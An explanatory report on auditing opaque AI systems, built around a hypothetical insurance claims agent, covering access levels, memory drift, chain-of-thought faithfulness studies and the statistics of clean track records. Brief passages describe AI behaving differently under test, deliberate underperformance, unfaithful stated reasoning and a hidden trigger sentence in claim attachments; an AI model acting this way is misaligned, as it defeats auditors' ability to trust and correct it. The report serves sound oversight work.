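# Auditing AI systems that cannot be inspected: what past performance can and cannot show

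## What does it mean to audit an AI system that cannot be inspected?

An AI audit is a structured check of whether claims about an AI system are true, carried out by someone independent of its developers. An auditor may check that a hiring tool treats applicants of different races alike, or that a diagnostic program misses no more tumours than its maker claims. Audits can be voluntary or required by law. According to Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, New York City requires an audit before an employer first uses an automated hiring tool and every year after that.

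Many AI systems that auditors assess are opaque, meaning that auditors can see a system's outputs but cannot follow how it reached them. They therefore judge the system by its results in trial runs, simulations on old cases, and records of use. These results are all from the past, but whoever asks for the audit usually wants to know about the system's future decisions.

Suppose an insurer gives its claims to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agent reads each claim, compares it with the policy and decides what to pay. It has decided 3,000 claims so far, and people have checked every one and found no serious error. After each case, the agent also writes a lesson into its memory, a store of notes that it consults on later claims. The insurer wants to know how far it can rely on the agent from now on.

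### The claim and the evidence

Writers on AI auditing broadly agree on what an audit is but differ on the details. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) ask that an audit be systematic, independent and based on evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a way to audit the companies that build the most capable systems. Within an audit, they distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or describes what a system does. The insurer already has plenty of evaluation but lacks a claim precise enough for anyone to verify.

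Definitions of "audit" differ most on how independent the auditor must be. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also counts the checks that an organisation runs on itself, which its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) list as "first party" audits. Internal audits help builders improve their products, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not find them credible and rarely see the results. Internal audits also fall short of the independence that Brundage and colleagues require. This report uses the stricter definition, which requires an independent auditor. The insurer's check of its 3,000 claims is therefore not an audit, though an auditor could use it as evidence in one.

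Financial auditors have the most detailed account of what a claim is. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), breaks a financial statement into management's assertions. When management reports inventory of four million dollars, it asserts that the goods existed on a given date, that nothing was left out, that the value is right and that the company holds the rights to the goods. An auditor can find some of these assertions true and others false.

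"The agent works well" also needs to be made specific. It could mean that the agent made no serious error in the 3,000 claims it has decided. It could mean that the agent errs seriously in fewer than one in a thousand claims of the kind it now receives, or that it will stay below that rate next year, or that it never pays one ethnic group less than another for the same loss. Each meaning calls for different evidence. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, shows the problem with leaving such a statement vague. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts that the news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score matched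 the same actual rate of reoffending in each. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness, and more data would not have settled which one the tool had to meet.

Audit evidence is whatever the auditor relies on for a conclusion, such as test results, records, documents or inspection of internals. The PCAOB explicitly includes information that contradicts management's assertions, and it judges evidence by its sufficiency and appropriateness. Sufficiency means quantity, and appropriateness means quality, which covers both relevance to the claim and reliability. More evidence does not make up for poor quality. If the insurer's checkers had only compared each payment with the agent's own summary of the claim, another 3,000 such checks would add very little, because they would never catch an error in the summary.

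The standard also tells auditors to test whether information produced by the company is accurate and complete. Here, that means checking whether the log of 3,000 claims leaves out any on which the agent crashed or gave up. Even if the insurer has a full log, competent checkers and a sensible definition of a serious error, the hard part of the problem remains.

### Three sources of opacity

A system can be opaque for three quite different reasons, and people who complain about "black boxes" often run them together.

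Secrecy is the simplest reason an AI system cannot be inspected. Someone knows how the system works, or at least has the documents, but will not share that information. They may have a good reason. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety-relevant details should stay confidential because publishing them would help thieves and attackers. The remedies are legal and practical, and other industries have used them for decades. Auditors can sign a nondisclosure agreement, work on the company's premises, or run their tests in a secure environment that releases only the results.

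Lack of expertise in the reader is a different obstacle. An insurance supervisor could have the agent's complete source code and test reports and still learn nothing from them. The remedy is to hire someone who can read them, but this can be difficult because experts are few and many of them own shares in the companies under audit.

The last source is the system itself. Training shapes a language model's behaviour by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. No programmer wrote a rule for when a water-damage claim is suspicious. If the model has something like a rule, it is spread across the weights, and nobody, including the developer, can yet reliably translate them into reasons. Combining models makes their behaviour even harder to understand. Brundage and colleagues expect systems of several interacting models whose solutions will be hard to understand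 even for someone who can read the models' chains of thought, the notes they write while working towards an answer.

Money and contracts can overcome secrecy and readers' lack of expertise, but they can't make a model's learned internals understandable. When a vendor calls its product a black box, it is therefore worth asking which kind of opacity it means. Even if nobody can explain the model, the training data, failed tests and incident log may be records that somebody could readily inspect.

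Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from explainability, which is why an opaque system can still be audited. A system is explainable when people can understand how it reaches its decisions. It is auditable when an outsider can assess it systematically against set standards, which mostly requires documentation, traceable data and access to logs. The claims agent could be easy to audit even if its decisions are hard to explain.

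### What the auditor may see

How much of a system an auditor gets to see is a separate matter from how much of it anyone understands. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, supply the usual vocabulary:

- Black-box access is permission to send inputs to a system and observe the outputs, and nothing more.
- White-box access is access to the internals of a model, such as its weights and its activations (the values that the network computes while it processes an input).
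- Outside-the-box access is access to information about how developers built a system and how people use it, such as training data, documents and internal test results.

Grey-box access reveals some of a system's internals. In practice, the level of access depends on who the auditor is. Vadlamani and colleagues place internal teams at the white-box end, trusted third parties in the grey-box middle, and outside researchers and ordinary users at the black-box end. Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum.

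White-box access removes secrecy, but it does not by itself make a model's learned internals understandable. An auditor who has every weight of the claims agent's model has a very long list of numbers, and may not be able to find the reasons for the model's decisions in them. This is the sense in which such a system "cannot be inspected", even when the auditor is free to open it.

### Tests, backtests and track records

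Evidence about results comes in three kinds, which are easy to confuse because each can be summarized in the same sort of sentence, such as "no serious errors in 3,000 cases".

In a test, the auditor chooses the inputs. For the claims agent, these might be invented claims, some honest, some fraudulent, and some with a page missing. A backtest simulates how a system would have performed on past data. The auditor runs the agent over claims that human adjusters closed in earlier years and compares its decisions with theirs, or with facts that emerged later. A track record consists of the outcomes of decisions the system made in real use, as with the insurer's 3,000 claims.

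Cen and Alur distinguish retrospective audits from prospective ones. Retrospective audits look at past behaviour, such as a track record. Prospective audits examine a system before release or test it on situations it has not yet met. A backtest combines the two, because it uses real past cases but produces new decisions that nobody acted on. No claimant received the money, appealed against a refusal, or told other people which kinds of story the agent accepts. The last omission matters because people adjust their behaviour to a deployed system's outputs, and data from before the system existed cannot include those adjustments.

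### How a system changes after the audit

A frozen system stays the same between the audit and its use. A self-revising system changes its behaviour through its own experience, by updating its weights, storing memories or acquiring tools. The claims agent revises itself, if only by taking notes. But a system can also change because its owner or supplier changes it, and an auditor has to reckon with both. The main routes are these:

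- The operator retrains the model on a schedule, say every quarter, using recent cases. The change has a date, and the operator can keep the old version for comparison.
- The system updates its weights continuously as it works. There is then no clear moment at which one version ends and the next begins.
- The system stores memories. The weights stay as they were, but the notes go into the model's input when a new case arrives, and a different input can produce a different decision.
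- The system gains new tools, such as a fraud database or a small program that it has written for itself, and can now do things that it could not do when the auditor looked.
- The provider replaces the underlying model. An insurer that rents its model from a developer may find a new one behind the same name without having touched anything.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how users access the system, and to lapse when one of those conditions no longer holds. They concede that nobody has agreed on how large a change must be for a finding to lapse.

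Existing rules mostly treat change as a single event. According to Cen and Alur's survey of legislation, the EU's AI Act calls for a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, and Canada's directive on automated decisions calls for one after major changes. Retraining or replacing a model can count as such an event, but the gradual build-up of memory is hard to treat as one. The claims agent's model may have the same version number and weights as on its first day, but the agent now works with notes from 3,000 cases that it did not have then. No single note would seem like a major change, and only measurement can show whether all of them together amount to one.

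### From the evidence to the next decision

Cen and Alur represent the system under audit as a function $f$. With black-box access, the auditor supplies inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and observes only the outputs $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_N)$. Any conclusion that goes beyond those $N$ input-output pairs rests on three inferences, even if the auditor does not state them.

The auditor draws conclusions about all cases from a sample, and whether this works depends on how the sample was chosen. The PCAOB lets auditors examine every item, draw a sample, or pick specific items because they look suspicious or have a history of error, but it forbids them to project results from picked items to the whole population. Much AI testing relies on picked items, because testers look for inputs that make a model misbehave. Finding such an input proves that a failure exists but doesn't show how common it is.

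The insurer avoids the problem for its 3,000 closed claims because it checked all of them. But those claims are only a sample when used to judge future claims, and the sample isn't random because it consists of the claims that arrived first.

The auditor also infers how a system will behave in use from how it behaves in tests. This inference is sound for a fixed function that receives the same inputs in both settings, but neither condition is safe to assume. Cen and Alur are more confident. They argue that people can behave differently when they know an auditor is watching, but that the results of querying an AI system are guaranteed to be faithful to how it would behave in practice. Yet Volkswagen's diesel cars, which Vadlamani and colleagues cite as a warning, contained software that behaved one way in the emissions test and another on the road. Brundage and colleagues expect more capable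 AI systems to become more likely to perform badly on purpose when that serves some end. Even without deception, users bring requests that no tester thought of. The PCAOB similarly cautions that directly observing a process provides evidence only about the moment of observation, and that being watched may alter the process. A track record is stronger evidence than a test on this point because it comes from use, though only from use as it was at the time.

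Finally, the auditor draws conclusions about the system that will act from the system examined. Unless the system is frozen, this inference needs an argument. Cen and Alur count it as a merit of black-box audits that they need no updating when the underlying algorithm changes. This is true of the procedure, since the auditor can send the same questions to the new system, but the old answers came from the old $f$ and may not hold for the new one.

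Let $m_k$ be the contents of the agent's memory after $k$ claims. Its decision on claim $x_k$ depends on both the claim and its memory at that moment, so the record consists of $f(x_1, m_0)$, $f(x_2, m_1)$ and so on up to $f(x_{3000}, m_{2999})$. If every case adds a note, the agent was in a different state for each of those decisions. It will decide the next claim with memory $m_{3000}$, which it did not have for any decision in the record.

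## Is an opaque AI system any different from a person whose judgement we cannot see into?

The insurer used claims adjusters before it had an agent. An adjuster's memory also grows with every claim. Nobody could see inside her head to learn why she doubted a claimant's story, and the insurer judged her largely by her results. The insurer may reasonably ask why it should require more from the agent. If the comparison holds, a long clean record should be as good a reason to rely on the agent as it was to rely on the adjuster.

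### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Judges, doctors and recruiters often decide by hunch, and the reasons they give afterwards may not match the process that produced the decision. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument but sets it out clearly as two premises:

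1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that opaque AI be more transparent.

Zerilli and colleagues still want AI systems to come with the kind of explanations that people give one another. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", in which we explain what someone does by the beliefs and aims that would make it reasonable. "She refused the claim because she thought the receipt was forged" is an explanation of this kind, and we wouldn't also ask how her neurons produced the decision. By the same standard, an explanation of the agent's refusal should mention the receipt and can leave out the weights.

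The double-standard argument answers some complaints about AI better than others. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) opens with Eric Loomis, an American who received a six-year sentence partly because an algorithm rated him likely to reoffend. He appealed, arguing that he could not learn how the algorithm had reached its rating because it was proprietary. The owner could have largely met this complaint about secrecy by opening its files. The argument is stronger when the owner has disclosed everything and still nobody can follow the decision.

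### How well people know their own reasons

Whether AI is at least as transparent as people depends on how opaque people are, and psychologists have found that people are surprisingly opaque even to themselves. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by each examined four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an observer would.

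In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of these swaps. When they did not notice, they readily explained the choice, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this "choice blindness".

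So a person can sincerely and fluently give a reason that had nothing to do with their decision. It is much less clear how often this happens to professionals. Picking stockings takes no training and nothing depends on the answer, whereas an adjuster may follow a checklist, write down her reasons at the time and have a supervisor who reads them.

People nevertheless feel that they understand human decision-makers. Bonezzi and colleagues recruited about 1,200 people online for three experiments. Each participant read about a decision made by either a person or an algorithm, then rated how well they understood the process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half gave the rating straight away. The other half first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to make people notice the gaps in what they know.

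| Decision | Decision-maker | Average rating given straight away | Average rating given after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Risk of reoffending | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Assessing video interviews | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Assessing video interviews | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing disease from scans | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
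| Diagnosing disease from scans | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

The ratings for people started higher and fell further. Bonezzi and colleagues attribute this partly to projection, in which people imagine how they would make the decision and assume that another person does the same. In another experiment, participants' sense of how they would assess a defendant correlated more strongly with their claimed understanding of a judge (0.76) than with their claimed understanding of an algorithm (0.48).

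These results help explain why the public asks more of algorithms. They do not show that judges and algorithms are equally opaque, because the members of the public who gave the ratings knew nothing about how either one worked. An auditor with an adjuster's file notes and training manual has information about how the adjuster works that those raters lacked.

### What a model's stated reasons are worth

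Language models give reasons too, often in a chain of thought before the answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful when it reports the considerations that actually produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' reasoning is faithful with an experiment similar to the one with the stockings. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

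The models did better than the shoppers on the crudest comparison, since none of the shoppers mentioned position. But the tasks are too different to support a ranking, and the models' rates depend heavily on the test. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, planted no hints. They asked models whether one thing was greater than another and then, separately, whether the second was greater than the first. Some models gave the same answer both times, with a plausible argument for each. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of question pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had left out three-quarters of the hints in the other test, did it on only 0.04% when it reasoned at length first. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and an auditor would have to repeat the measurements on whichever model is in use.

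Researchers can sometimes check a model's stated reason against its internal workings, which nobody could have done with Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the method children learn at school, adding the last digits and carrying the one.

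An auditor without that kind of access can still test a stated reason by experiment. If the claims agent writes that it refused a claim because the invoice was dated before the flood, the auditor can correct the date, change nothing else and run the claim again. If the agent still refuses, the date cannot have been the whole reason.

People are also arguably more transparent than these experiments suggest, because giving a reason commits a person to it. An adjuster who says she refused a claim because the receipt had no date has some motive to refuse similar claims later, since her colleagues will call her inconsistent if she pays one. Later choice-blindness experiments support this. When participants saw the same pairs of faces again, they tended to pick the face they had defended, even though they had originally rejected it. A reason that was false when given can therefore become a fair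 guide to what the person does next.

This objection attacks the first premise, that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people. It works well against the separate programs that many developers use to explain an opaque model. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the opaque model's outputs around a single case and lists the features that seem to have mattered, but that list has no effect on what the opaque model does next. It is harder to say whether the objection applies to the claims agent, because the agent has a memory. A reason it records there may shape its later decisions, as the adjuster's reasons do, but a bad reason would also spread to every similar claim.

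### Equal opacity and unequal risk

Hill disputes only the second premise. He argues that even if people and AI systems are equally transparent, their hidden processes may not be equally dangerous. Human thinking evolved slowly and works similarly in most people, whereas AI systems change fast, learn from very different data and pursue whatever goals their builders gave them. Hill's extreme example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry about an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would choose to do, however obscure their motives. His everyday example is discrimination. People will continue to be prejudiced in predictable ways, but an AI system may discriminate in new ways that are harder to spot.

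Hill denies that this is a double standard, because he would apply the same test to people. If there were new kinds of humans who changed as fast as AI and might be as indifferent to human concerns, he would not entrust decisions to them either. He judges both people and AI by how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are.

He asserts these differences without measuring them, and the human record on discrimination is worse than "safe" suggests. The point about predictability is much stronger. Insurers know that adjusters get tired, favour friends and occasionally take bribes, so they have built controls such as second signatures on large payments. The agent might pay any claim whose attachments contain a certain hidden sentence, and a control designed for people would probably miss that failure.

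The need to repair machines is another reason to ask more of them. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight software pushed the nose of the aircraft down after a faulty sensor reading. Using the intentional stance, we could fairly say that the software treated the plane as close to stalling, but to fix the aircraft, engineers needed to know that the software relied on a single sensor. People also have a right to privacy, which limits how far anyone may pry into an adjuster's mind, while a model has no comparable claim. Both points count against the second premise, since they justify asking more of machines even if machines and people are equally transparent.

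### Trust without explanation

Someone who concedes that AI systems are more opaque than people can still argue that trust doesn't require transparency. We trust a thermometer because it gives the right temperature, though few of us could explain how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

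On this view, whoever decides most accurately should decide. London (2018), in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, says that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods, despite robust evidence that those methods often outperform clinicians. But the argument depends on having such evidence for the system in question. Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that it may harm society to hold "inscrutable yet more accurate" algorithms to higher standards than people. As Young (2022) points out in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, that conclusion depends heavily on the words "yet more accurate", and somebody has to show that the algorithms are more accurate in hiring, healthcare or criminal punishment.

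Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a philosophical version of this position for medical AI, which they call computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek had first set it out for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). It holds that people are justified in believing a system's result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. They do not have to be able to follow the process. Let $T$ be the event that the system's next results are trustworthy. The theory then says that

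$$P(T \mid \text{the system is reliable}) > P(T \mid \text{the system is unreliable and has been lucky so far}).$$

The inequality is hard to dispute, but a reliable system and a lucky one can have the same record, and the auditor has to work out which one they are auditing. Durán and Jongsma list four indicators of reliability, and a track record, meaning the history of successful and failed implementations, is only one of them. Developers can also compare the system's results with known solutions and experimental data, or run a robustness analysis, which shows whether a result is merely an artefact of the model. The fourth indicator is the judgement of experts.

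Durán (2025) states in *Beyond transparency* that reliability is a propensity to produce true results, not merely a track record. His example is a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used over 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of accuracy, which means that, given one photograph from each group, it would rank the two correctly about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably believe that a person is a criminal on the basis of the network's output. He also wonders whether the network would score as well on a larger and more varied set of photographs. An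 auditor should share that doubt, because the pattern may come from how someone selected the photographs for each group.

Computational reliabilism therefore requires more than a good track record. But Durán does not say how the indicators confer reliability, so an auditor cannot use the theory to decide what to conclude when the test results are good and the experts are uneasy. A system's reliability also depends on where it is used. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

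They also separate believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can accept the prediction and say they are putting safety first. Their choice depends on how they weigh the harms, and the algorithm's record cannot settle that. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma report that one of the commentators' most prominent worries was whether reliabilism can replace transparency.

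### When a human record deserves trust

The comparison with experts also assumes that experts' records deserve trust, and some do not. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to work out which ones do. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied the skilled intuition of people such as fire commanders. Despite starting from opposing views of expert judgement, they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the expert must have had a real chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's own confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition deserves trust.

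A fire commander mostly meets both conditions, since fires follow physical laws and the effects of a bad decision appear within minutes. Stock picking offers little regularity, and fund managers' past returns only weakly predict their later ones. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician whose excellent record of predicting which patients would develop typhoid made him seem gifted. He examined patients' tongues with his fingers and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself.

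Machine learning also depends on regularities, and training cannot reveal a pattern that isn't there. A machine can get more practice than a person, because it can learn from more cases than anyone could see in a lifetime. Opaque systems most often fall short on feedback. *Intelligible Models for Healthcare* (Caruana et al., 2015) discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, yet rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their risk of dying. The prediction was accurate as long as doctors kept treating asthmatics as high-risk. A hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care would have put those patients in danger.

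People who value accuracy over explanation can reply that the hospital should only use the network for the task it was tested on. That seems right, but someone has to notice when the task has changed. In this case, researchers noticed the problem because a simpler, readable model had learned the same pattern from the data.

For the claims agent, the answer depends on the type of claim. Burst pipes are regular enough to learn from, while fraudsters change their methods once the old ones stop working. The agent's feedback seems unreliable for both. It writes its lesson straight after each case, perhaps before anyone has checked the decision. A missed fraud may come to light years later or never. When the agent wrongly refuses an honest claim and the claimant gives up, the file looks like a correct refusal, and the agent can draw the wrong lesson from it, as the typhoid doctor did. An auditor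 should find out whether the results of the insurer's 3,000 checks ever reached the agent's memory.

Meeting both conditions is less reassuring in a machine than in a person. Kahneman and Klein were writing about human learners, and we have a fair idea of which cues people pick up. Wu and Zhang's network had a label for every photograph it was trained on, but we still don't know what it learned from them.

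### What the auditor can do with each

Auditing people from outside is slow. Cen and Alur imagine testing a firm's human recruiters for discrimination. The auditor would have to gather everyone involved in hiring, hand them a stack of applications and watch them decide. Researchers can keep a test secret so that recruiters don't change their behaviour. Bertrand and Mullainathan, whose study Cen and Alur cite, answered real job advertisements with fictitious CVs that were identical except for the name. CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. But this method measures discrimination across a whole labour market, and it would take a great many CVs to show anything about one recruiter.

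An auditor can make a program repeat a decision from the same starting point, whereas a human adjuster would remember the claim from the first time. If the insurer saved the agent's memory after each claim, the auditor can restore $m_{1499}$, the memory the agent had when it decided claim 1,500, and rerun that claim with only the claimant's name changed. He can do this a hundred times, in case the output varies between runs, and do the same for every other claim in the log. He can't do this if nobody kept the old memories or if the provider has withdrawn the model the agent was using. The results also apply to real claims only if the agent behaves the same way in a test as it does at work.

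Copies of an agent also share its flaws. Suppose that a new kind of forged invoice would fool one adjuster in twenty. If many adjusters share the work, about 5% of those forgeries get through. If one agent handles every claim and there is a 5% chance that the forgery fools it, the average loss is the same, but the insurer will usually lose nothing and will occasionally pay every such forgery until somebody notices. The flaw is also easier to find in the agent, provided that someone thinks of the right test. If the agent treats such invoices consistently, a few forged examples are enough to expose the weakness, whereas the insurer would have to test its adjusters one by one.

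People can also be held responsible for what they do. An adjuster who cheats may lose her job or end up in court, which gives her a reason to stay careful after the auditor has left. The agent has nothing comparable to lose, so responsibility has to fall on the insurer or the vendor, and the law on how to divide it is still developing. In medicine, *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* describes the question of who is responsible as not fully resolved when an AI-supported diagnosis contributes to harming a patient.

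The insurer also never relied on an adjuster's record alone. She had passed exams and worked under supervision, and insurers had employed thousands of people with similar training before her. They knew roughly how often such people made serious mistakes and how slowly their habits changed, so even 200 clean cases could reasonably be enough evidence to rely on a new adjuster. There is no comparable population for the agent. Earlier models differed from it in ways that nobody fully understands, and a hundred copies of it count as only one example. The case for relying on it therefore has to rest far more on its own 3,000 decisions.

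## How much does a clean record prove if nothing changes?

Even under ideal conditions, the 3,000 clean decisions would prove less than most people would expect. Under these conditions, the agent's notes never affected its decisions, so it was in effect a frozen system, and it will stay frozen. Its operational profile, the mix of cases it handles, is stable. The claims are independent, meaning that an error on one doesn't change the chance of an error on the next. The insurer's checkers also noticed every serious error.

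### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent makes a serious error on any one claim. It decides one claim without such an error with probability $1-p$, and $n$ claims in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. A high error rate would make a long clean record very unlikely. The auditor can therefore look for the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring, and reject anything higher:

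$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ clean cases, the error rate is below about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$.

For the claims agent, $3/3{,}000$ is 0.1%. If the insurer then gives it a million claims, the record is compatible with up to 1,000 serious errors among them. The agent may well be much better. An agent that never errs would have the same record, but so would 37% of agents that err on average once in every 3,000 claims.

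"95% confidence" means that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of handling all 3,000 claims without an error. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this agent's rate is below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe about the agent before seeing the record.

### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

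The bound is inversely proportional to $n$, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many clean cases. The last column of this table assumes the agent decides 100 claims a day.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases for 95% confidence | Clean cases for 99% confidence | Time needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 10 months |
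| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 82 years |

An insurer might be content with the second or third row, but safety engineers have long faced much stricter targets. The best-known example is the requirement that critical systems in airliners fail catastrophically less than once in a billion ($10^9$) hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years.

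Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. Bayesian statisticians start from a prior, which is a set of beliefs about how likely each possible failure rate is, and update it as evidence arrives. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no useful prior knowledge should expect after watching a program run for $t_0$ hours without failure. If the program fails at a constant rate $\lambda$, it survives $t_0$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Treating all values of $\lambda$ as equally plausible at the outset, and weighting each by how well it explains the clean record, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

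$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda (t_0+t)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda} = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half, so after any clean period the observer has an even chance of seeing another of the same length. The same reasoning gives the claims agent roughly a 91% chance of handling its next 300 claims without a serious error, a 50% chance for the next 3,000 and a 9% chance for the next 30,000.

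To have an even chance of seeing a billion more hours without failure, the observer would need to have seen a billion already. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can disagree about how to represent ignorance, but no reasonable choice closes a gap of several orders of magnitude. They also don't deny that extremely reliable software exists. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But it is hard to know that a system is this reliable before many copies have been in use for a long time.

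Testing many copies at once saves time, but it can still take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If a system acts once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing can represent an enormous amount of use. The claims agent is closer to this case than to a flight computer, because an auditor could run thousands of test claims in parallel. But somebody also has to decide whether each answer was right, and for insurance claims that takes far longer than producing the answer.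 Computing got cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that very long simulated tests had become feasible for some software. They wrote that this shifts the main doubt from the number of tests to whether the test equipment and the method of marking the answers can be trusted.

Two other ways around the problem mostly fail. One is to keep testing and repair each fault as it appears. This has diminishing returns because frequent faults show up early and rare ones remain. In test data from a military-style command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini estimated that the average time to the next failure was 289 time units after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. That is less than a fourfold increase, for nearly twelve times as much total testing.

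Using redundancy to reduce the testing needed relies on the systems failing independently. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every output, and each fails once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs, so modest tests of each program would be enough to show that the whole is extremely reliable. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so an insurer that has a second language model check the first should expect shared failures too. It can only find out how often both are wrong by watching the pair for as long as it would have had to watch a single system.

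### Conservative Bayesian inference

Auditors usually know something about an agent before they examine its record, perhaps how the developer tested it or how similar products have performed. Bayesian statistics can use this knowledge, but it ordinarily requires a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible error rate. Few people could honestly supply one, and a small change in a made-up prior can change the result a great deal.

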